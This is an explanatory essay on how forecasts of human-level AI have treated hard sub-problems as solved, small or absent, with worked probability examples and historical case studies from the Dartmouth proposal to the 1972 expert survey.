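# How AGI forecasts that treat hard problems as solved have fared, and how to test them

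## How a forecast can leave out the hard part

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when it would arrive. Many reached their date by treating some hard part of the problem as already solved, as small, or as equivalent to something simpler. Others made the opposite mistake and expected delays from obstacles that were quickly overcome or that engineers found ways to avoid.

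A timeline forecast states when human-level AI will arrive, as a date, a range or a probability distribution. Forecasters have different events in mind, so their dates can't be treated as forecasts of the same thing. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, mean a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, which requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the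 point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Some people mean a still later event. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists the time until AI has some effect in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Any such date depends on a view of the work that remains. A sub-problem is one of the separate things that must work before human-level AI exists, such as vision, language or learning on the job. An assumed-away difficulty is a sub-problem that the forecaster treats as solved, as small, or as reducible to something simpler, without showing that it is. A forecaster who argues that vision is nearly solved and gives evidence has not assumed the difficulty away, because others can check the claim.

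### Three ways for a difficulty to disappear

A forecaster can leave out the hard part by treating it as already solved. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". On a plain reading, the remaining task was to widen the range of problems these machines could handle. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts, cautions that it is unclear what Simon meant.

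The forecaster can also admit that the sub-problem is open but treat it as small. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the earliest researchers saw their ignorance of how humans think as "a minor problem", and most of them expected to overcome it within years. Reduction is a similar approach, in which the forecaster claims that a simpler component can stand in for something hard, or that more of some resource will produce it. Several early researchers reduced intelligence to chess, believing that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect.

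Later reductions use three terms. A point neuron is a model of a nerve cell that adds up its inputs at a single point and ignores the cell's branching shape, reducing the cell to little more than a switch. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Researchers measure AI training in total FLOP and the speed of a machine or brain in FLOP per second. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Forecasters can reasonably use these quantities, but they go wrong when they treat a quantity as the ability itself without arguing that the two are equivalent.

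The third possibility is that a forecast never mentions the sub-problem. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is true of some of the best-known recent forecasts. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, he says, so they leave out the messiness of real work, and so do the forecasts that extrapolate from them. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems complete far shorter pieces of real work than those forecasts imply. The size of this omission is disputed, since the AI Futures Project moved its own dates closer in the same month. Omissions of this kind are generally the hardest to catch, because the forecast contains no statement about the sub-problem for a critic to quote.

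### What an omission does to the date

Suppose AGI requires solving three independent sub-problems, which researchers work on in parallel, and each has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years. The chance that all three are solved in that time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A forecaster who forgets one sub-problem will say 25%, and one who forgets two will say 50%, four times the right answer, even though their estimate for the remaining sub-problem is correct. Leaving out a requirement never lowers the estimate, because including it would multiply the total by a number no greater than one.

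To turn these probabilities into dates, we also assume that an unsolved sub-problem has the same chance of being solved each year. The probability that a single sub-problem is solved within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/10), and the probability that all *n* are solved by then is that value raised to the power *n*. Setting this second probability to one half and solving for *t* gives the median wait.

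| Sub-problems the forecaster counts | Chance of full success within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 23 years |
| Two | 25% | 18 years |
| One | 50% | 10 years |

So one forgotten sub-problem brings the median date forward by about five years, and two bring it forward by about thirteen.

The example overstates the error from forgetting a sub-problem in some cases and understates it in others. If a single advance would solve all three together, the chance is 50% however many the forecaster lists, so forgetting some of them doesn't change the forecast. If work on each can start only when the one before it is finished, the median time to solve all three rises to about 39 years, and a forecaster who forgets one gives a median about 14 years too early. The error is small when the forgotten sub-problem is easy. If it were 95% likely to be solved within the decade, the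 forecaster would say 25% when the correct figure was just under 24%.

A critical assumption is one whose failure would move the forecast date by years. A recent candidate concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and one of his four reasons was that he had lowered the horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, as he then estimated, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Requiring a hundred years instead of one would push it back by more than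 two years. The choice of requirement is a judgement, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to their milestone.

### Early, overconfident, or right by luck

A forecast can be bad in several ways, and critics often confuse them. A biased forecast gives a date that is too early or too late. An overconfident one gives a range too narrow, or a probability too extreme, for how often such claims prove right. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, plus or minus ten years. His forecast had both faults, because the central date was too early and the range was too narrow. With a margin of sixty years, he would still have been early but not overconfident. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, said in 1977 that the work would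 take "five to 500 years", a range that is hard to call overconfident but also hard to plan around.

Assuming a difficulty away tends to cause both faults. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a forecast doesn't cover the futures in which its hidden assumption fails. Once someone states the assumption, the range has to widen, which makes the forecast less informative but more likely to be true.

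Forecasters can also be overconfident that progress will be slow. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Either their range was too narrow or their model leaned towards slow progress, and we can't tell which from one surprise. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar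 measure of its own models.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose that, in the example above, a forecaster forgets one sub-problem but is too pessimistic about the other two and gives each of them 35%. The product is about 12%, almost exactly the true figure, so readers can't detect the two errors from the headline number. The errors show up later, when both of the listed sub-problems have been solved and the forecaster expects human-level AI at once, even though the third is still unsolved.

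Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so people score nearer predictions instead. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their scenario had been too fast. They estimated that progress on its numerical measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts he had made as a member of an expert panel. Three of the five outcomes fell inside his stated intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow. This hints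 at a bias, but five outcomes are far too few to establish how well calibrated he is.

### The opposite error

Birds get both lift and thrust from flapping their wings, but engineers achieved powered flight by using a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust. Anyone who assumed that powered flight required a working flapping wing would have forecast too late a date.

Listing an unnecessary sub-problem makes a forecast too low. If a forecaster lists three sub-problems but only two are necessary, the forecast is 12.5% when it should be 25%, and the median date is five years too late. Forecasters often don't know whether the third is necessary. One who thinks it is 60% likely to be necessary should average the two cases by their probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 25% = 17.5%.

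The most striking recent case of an obstacle that mattered less than people thought comes from mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an apparent solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. This was partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insight, which in effect added a sub-problem to the list.

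Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a case in which AI may have bypassed a hard problem without solving it. In people, language is a distinct faculty, and brain damage can take away speech while leaving mathematics and chess intact. Language models train on predicting the next word, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this one task gave them a broad range of abilities, with no clear line between language and reasoning. But Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), asks why billions of hours of driving data have not produced a car that drives itself everywhere, when most teenagers learn in about 20 hours. Bach and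 LeCun may be naming real gaps, or human abilities that AI can do without. A forecaster who claims AI can do without an ability needs to support that claim, because merely asserting it is another way of assuming a hard problem away.

### Where matters stand, and what can count as evidence

AI capabilities had advanced fast by late November 2026. Inc. Russia reported that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude, had passed its main independent technical checks. Forecasts still differed by decades. Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had said 2050 for AGI as the institute defined it, assuming it arrives before 2100. There was also no agreement on whether AGI had already arrived. The head of the chip maker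 NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI had both said in September that it had, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Many dated forecasts therefore cannot yet be scored, including some whose date is close. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the annual *State of AI Report*, which grades its own predictions and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its last ten. Its newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but gives no definition, so Lee asks what anyone will grade that prediction against.

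The remaining evidence is indirect. Case histories can show how a particular omission came about, but people mostly retell the famous blunders, and the record of those is less reliable than it looks. Marvin Minsky denied making one of the most notorious predictions of 1970. Collections of forecasts and surveys cover more people, but their entries are less independent than the totals suggest. Muehlhauser found that three groups accounted for about 70% of one widely used collection, and that the earliest survey, from 1972, apparently did not ask for confidence levels, so it can't be used to test for overconfidence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, seem to be unusually keen on AI. Such records are the basis for the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the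 case at hand (the inside view). It is debatable whether forecasts from 1960 and 2026 count as similar cases.

Laboratory work on neurons can directly test a simplification such as treating a neuron as a switch. But even if a real neuron turns out to do much more than a switch, a machine may not need to, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Estimates of the brain's computing power give an amount of hardware but leave open whether anyone will know what to run on it. In experiments on judgement, researchers can control what people see and compare their answers with the truth, but only for questions that resolve soon.

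Numerical models at least have explicit inputs, so an auditor can apply sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs one at a time or together to see which ones affect the result. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a check on a model's robustness more than on its accuracy. It also can't test the effect of a sub-problem that the modeller left out, because there is no input to change.

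## Case histories from 1955 to 1985

The founders of AI made most of the forecasts that people now cite as warnings. Some of the original forecasts are milder than the versions people quote, and several came true decades late. For each one, it helps to know the exact claim, which part of the work the forecaster thought was small, and what that part turned out to require.

### The Dartmouth proposal

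*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten people to study the subject for two months the following summer. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It forecast "a significant advance" on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The forecast covered one summer's progress and gave no date for human-level AI.

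They acknowledged many of the gaps, including that nobody had precisely formulated their idea of how language works and that their conjecture about creativity was "clearly incomplete". But they played down the limits of computing power. They wrote that the machines of the day might be too slow and small for the higher functions of the brain, but that the "major obstacle" was programmers' inability to make full use of them. The IBM 701, one of those machines, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, point out that anyone who expected AI on such computers had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They add that this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time.

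They also think the organisers misjudged how much work description would take. The Dartmouth group understood concepts such as abstraction informally, had captured a little of that understanding in formal models, and supposed that the rest would follow. It didn't, and nobody ever wrote the full description. Today's language programs learned from enormous amounts of text, and their makers can't state the rules the programs follow. The Dartmouth plan therefore faced a real obstacle, which later researchers avoided by using a different method and vastly more computing. McCarthy's own explanation was that "AI is harder than we thought", a quotation Muehlhauser found in a history of the field.

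### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon gave his talk about machines that think on 14 November 1957, at a banquet in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell published it as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The argument depends on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. People can state a well-structured problem explicitly and in numbers, and can solve it by known methods that are practical to run. An ill-structured problem may have words for its variables, a vague goal, or no practical algorithm. Simon granted that most of the important decisions in business were ill-structured, but he said that researchers had begun to program computers to solve these problems too (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020).

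He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers would also write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and Clifford Shaw, found proofs in logic. A computer in Illinois composed counterpoint, and others could play basic chess, at a level that an account from the Social Science Research Council calls amateurish. Most of these tasks have exact goals, since a proof is either valid or not and a king is either mated or not. The programs were therefore evidence that computers could handle symbols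 and problems that lacked algorithms, but hardly any evidence about whether they could handle vague goals. Simon's own example of a vague goal was judging the quality of an educational system, and no program on his list did anything comparable.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, though a person had posed it. If the proofs that AI companies reported in 2026 hold up, the prediction has come true on any reading, almost sixty years late. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics count. Some psychologists wrote their theories as programs, but most never did.

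In an e-mail exchange about where his chess prediction had appeared in print, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That assessment is defensible only if the deadline doesn't count. He had also kept the underlying assumption. In his 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, he saw no reason to suppose that AI needed new concepts or techniques to handle ill-structured problems. Newell's career suggests otherwise. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that stopped the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, and he was still working on them thirty years later.

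The early researchers who reduced intelligence to chess believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them. Experiments with chess players suggest instead that much of a master's skill is a store of familiar chess positions, which is no help with anything else. Dr. Dobb's describes tests in which the former world champion Max Euwe saw a midgame position for five to ten seconds and rebuilt it without error, while weaker players made more mistakes. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, everyone did badly. Deep Blue's success didn't reveal any general principles either. It won by examining around 200 million positions a second, an ability of little use outside chess.

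At least one chess expert recalls, on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, that he immediately laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess to believe it. But he misdates the speech to 1956 and wrongly calls it a presidential address, so his memory of doubting the forecast may also be unreliable.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced a machine called the perceptron, which he described as capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". Its light sensors connect at random to a layer of simplified nerve cells called "association units". One set of units pushes the machine towards answer 1 and the other towards answer 0, and the set with the stronger total signal wins. A unit grows stronger whenever it is active, and feedback makes the winning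 set grow faster. If an experimenter forces the answer 1 for squares and 0 for circles, a new square will tend to activate units that earlier squares strengthened, and the machine will answer 1.

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each set, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on figures it had seen and 85% on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7%. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions. But this perceptron needed an experimenter to force the right answers, and without one it eventually gave the same answer to everything. His claim about learning without human training rested on a theorem about a modified version, which he was still simulating and had not yet built.

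Near the end of the article, Rosenblatt leapt to a machine that would listen to one language and produce another. He suggested that linking a perceptron to an ordinary computer might get researchers past "the remaining obstacles of grammar and syntax". But he also put this translator a stage beyond what seemed attainable, expected no practical applications soon, and left open whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years".

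The press dropped the caveats. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes a later *Times* headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", about a machine with 400 light sensors. When an interviewer asked what the perceptron could not do, Rosenblatt answered "Love", "Hope" and "Despair" (reprinted by punctum books). Olazaran (1993), a sociologist who studied the dispute, notes that people have often accused Rosenblatt of exaggerating. Rosenblatt's article supports that charge on its opening page, but much less on its last.

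Rosenblatt had underrated the need to train more than one layer. A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. No choice of weights and threshold makes it fire only when exactly one input is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so θ is at least zero. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Rosenblatt's random wiring could handle a case this small. But Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that some patterns, such as whether a figure is all in one piece, can't be recognized by any perceptron in which each unit takes input from only a small part of the image.

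Researchers learned to train neural networks with several layers in the 1980s, and from 2012 large networks of this kind recognised objects in ordinary photographs. Rosenblatt had the right family of methods about half a century before they could do what he hoped.

Many of his critics made the opposite mistake and thought the 1969 proofs had settled the question. A textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes says that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing". Olazaran argues that the rise of symbolic AI, the rival school that wrote explicit rules, contributed a good deal to this verdict, and that the official history changed once networks revived in the late 1980s. A forecaster who relied on the proofs would have expected the obstacle to remain, but adding layers to the networks removed it.

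### Translation and vision

Grammar and syntax already had their own large research programme. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three.

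He thought the step from grammar to meaning was small. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated what it involves with the sentence "The box was in the pen", which follows a description of a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so the pen must be a playpen, but no grammar contains the sizes of pens. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, thought in 1963 that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning", which he called a formidable step.

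In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported to the US government, found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government stopped paying for translation research. The committee was right about the near term, but by 2013 computers could translate most passages at least understandably, according to *AI prediction case study 2* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013). The programs had learned from large collections of human translations, so nobody had to enter facts such as the sizes of pens by hand.

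Vision had an even shorter deadline. In July 1966, Papert's memo *The Summer Vision Project* assigned summer workers at his Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". The programs were to divide a camera image into objects and background, and finally to name the objects by matching them against a list. The group planned to start with balls and bricks on a plain background and move on by the end of August to objects such as cups and tools in cluttered scenes. The memo gave a team a narrower goal than the one in the popular retelling, where a professor asks one student to solve vision over a summer, but even the narrower goal was far out of reach.

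Rosenblatt had already described the hard part in 1958. He explained that matching against stored images works only if every shape appears at a standard size, position and angle, and that things which change shape, such as a man or an ocean wave, are "more baffling" still. The network that made the breakthrough in 2012 learned its own visual features from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Neither the photographs nor a computer able to process them existed in 1966.

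### Machines that can do everything

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the full passage and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon goes on to say which jobs people would keep. But Simon's reason is comparative advantage, which applies even when machines are better at everything. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounts and twice as good at digging, more gets done when the machine does the accounts and the person digs. The context therefore changes Simon's economic prediction about who would do which jobs, but leaves his technical claim largely intact. The technical claim failed in 1980, and no machine can yet do all the work that people do.

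I. J. Good, the British mathematician whose 1970 forecast has already come up, kept changing both his date and his event.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | An "explosive development in science" led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not by the end of the century |
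| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, his central date moved sixteen years later while eight years passed, although the two forecasts are not of quite the same event. His 1959 range was also conditional on people building the brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

In 1962, Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on the human form. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. His argument treated everything between the lizard and Newton as a matter of size and expense. He put the total at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50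 million to $5 billion.

Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", which means by 1992 to 1997 if a generation is 25 to 30 years. He pointed to programs that played games, handled abstract expressions and dealt with a little ordinary language, and treated getting from these to most of the intellect as the easier part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later called this the first-step fallacy. Minsky may also have underestimated the hardware needed. At a 1961 panel he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

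The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied it at the time and later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. Minsky may still have said something similar. His own account is that he had expected AI in four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no source for this before 1981. The safest course is to replace the *Life* quotation with the 1967 sentence, which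 Minsky published himself. Armstrong and colleagues, who are otherwise careful, cite Darrach's article on their first page as their example of a claim that AI was imminent.

### Moravec's paradox

The usual explanation for these failures is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that tasks people find hard, such as algebra or chess, need relatively little computation, while things a small child does without effort, such as seeing and walking, need a great deal. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills work so well that people don't notice them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we are bad at it. A forecaster who judges difficulty by human effort will therefore rank the remaining work in roughly the wrong order.

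If this is right, the perception and language forecasts should have been less accurate than the reasoning forecasts. Four of the forecasts name a task specific enough to check.

| Task | Latest date forecast | Roughly achieved | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 | 29 |
| Naming everyday objects in a scene | 1966 | 2012 | 46 |
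| Understandable translation | 1959 | By 2013 | Up to 54 |

The pattern fits, but it's fragile. It relies on a generous date for the theorem, which would be the latest of the four if dated to 2026. The paradox also can't explain why chess, the standard example of an easy task for computers, took thirty years longer than Simon expected. And the idea that reasoning takes little computation looks weaker now that the programs that reason best are very large neural networks.

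Knowing about the paradox would not have been enough to get the dates right either. Good thought the main difficulty was matching the intelligence of a lizard, and he said so a quarter of a century before Moravec's book. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in work in rough physical surroundings. Both had a fair idea of which problems were hard, but they still predicted dates that were far too early because they had no way of telling how hard those problems were.

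### What the sceptics got right

Shannon came closest to saying this at the time. At the same 1961 panel, he agreed that a computer can in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain, but added that the imitation might be very slow and that somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly. He said nobody could, because researchers didn't know the brain's wiring in detail or even how its separate parts worked. He thought pattern recognition and translation might therefore need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components carried out a function together and no single part had an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

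His timing holds up well. His description of functions spread over many components also fits modern neural networks, though these run on digital chips and didn't require an exact description of the brain. Shannon also warned of the opposite error, writing that predictions are usually too conservative because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

McCarthy and Minsky also failed to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs, who told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Pierce later chaired the ALPAC committee.

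Dreyfus attacked the whole programme in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and at greater length in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In the book he traced the field's optimism to four assumptions.

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information.
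- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be put into formal rules, whether or not people actually follow them.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which means the same in every situation.

Dreyfus countered that people pick out what matters in a situation without consulting rules, and that the meaning of a fact depends on its context. Bar-Hillel's pen is a small example. His criticism was largely correct for programs built from hand-written rules. *AI prediction case study 2* credits Dreyfus with the right reasons as well as the right conclusion, particularly on ambiguity in language and the role of unconscious processes in recognising objects. He also noticed a cycle of early success, lofty claims and disappointment in one branch of AI after another.

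Dreyfus went too far when he turned from existing programs to digital computers themselves. Asked what could be done towards building intelligent machines, he answered "Nothing directly", and he looked to "non-digital automata" in the long run. A computer beat him at chess in 1967 and another beat the world champion thirty years later, and the systems that now handle ambiguous language are all digital. Muehlhauser is more lenient, because Dreyfus makes clear elsewhere in the report that by "digital computer" he means one programmed with the methods of his day. That reading helps defend "Nothing directly", but it is harder to reconcile with his advice to look beyond digital machines. His epistemological point was partly right. Nobody could write the rules down, but a neural network is still a formal procedure, and it acquired much of the know-how that he thought formal procedures would miss.

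One reader of the 2013 case study objected that Dreyfus deserves little credit, because someone who always answers "never" will be right for years, whatever their reasons. The reply was that Dreyfus gave specific reasons that could be checked against the programs of the time. That is a fair defence of the 1965 report, though it doesn't show that he was a good forecaster in general.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He thought that automating particular tasks and modelling the nervous system were worthwhile, but that the attempt to join them in general-purpose robots had been disappointing. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, which can make a method that works with a few toy blocks fail completely in a real room. If a program has 30 options at each step and looks ten steps ahead, there are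 30¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 590 trillion.

This was accurate about the programs Lighthill saw, but it overstated the limits on future ones, because researchers found ways to avoid examining most of the sequences. Chess programs discard lines that can't affect the choice of move, and later programs learned from data which options to ignore. The British government used Lighthill's report as grounds to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

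### The boom of the 1980s

Funding returned within a decade, and the excitement that followed was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules within a narrow field. Popular histories often count this period as a second round of failed predictions about thinking machines, which Muehlhauser thinks is mostly wrong. One expert system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

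Few people in those years were forecasting human-level AI. A later search found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what might happen if the public expected too much. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Investors lost money when the boom ended, but their losses are weak evidence about AGI forecasts.

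### What case histories cannot show

These forecasts are all famous, most of them because they were wrong. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast the field would move. The optimists may have been more inclined to publish a date. Some estimates were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group didn't expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980, and he added that the period in which people and computers would work as partners might last ten years or 500. A 1972 survey of computer scientists also found opinion widely divided. We can't tell from the famous failures how often forecasters who assume a difficulty away turn out to be wrong, because there are no anecdotes about the ones who did so and were right.

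The causes are uncertain too. The Dartmouth plan may have failed because language was more complex than it looked, because the computers were too small, or because writing explicit rules was the wrong method. Each explanation fits, but each became easy to see only after someone had found what worked. If programmers had written rules that could handle language in 1975, historians would probably be praising the proposal as farsighted. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by every reasonable measure available beforehand, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, yet Dreyfus proved more reliable.

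Muehlhauser tried to estimate what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have shared the optimists' views if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to them, while more than 40 hours of reading would probably have brought him close to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know how Dreyfus's report would have struck him then, because he has only read it knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

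## What collections of forecasts and surveys show

Collections and surveys include forecasts that nobody later quoted, so they partly correct for a record made up mostly of famous failures. Some gather predicted dates for human-level AI, most of which are still in the future. Others gather short-range predictions that anyone can check, such as an AI system's test score at the end of the year.

### Dates for human-level AI

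In the 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so nearly three in five gave a date that was too early. But the largest group chose the longest option, which few people would have guessed from reading Simon or Minsky. That option covered any wait over 50 years, so someone who expected 55 years and someone who expected 500 would both have picked it.

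Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. For the decades in between, the main evidence is the dates that individuals chose to publish. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of these predictions. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The collection contains 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI.

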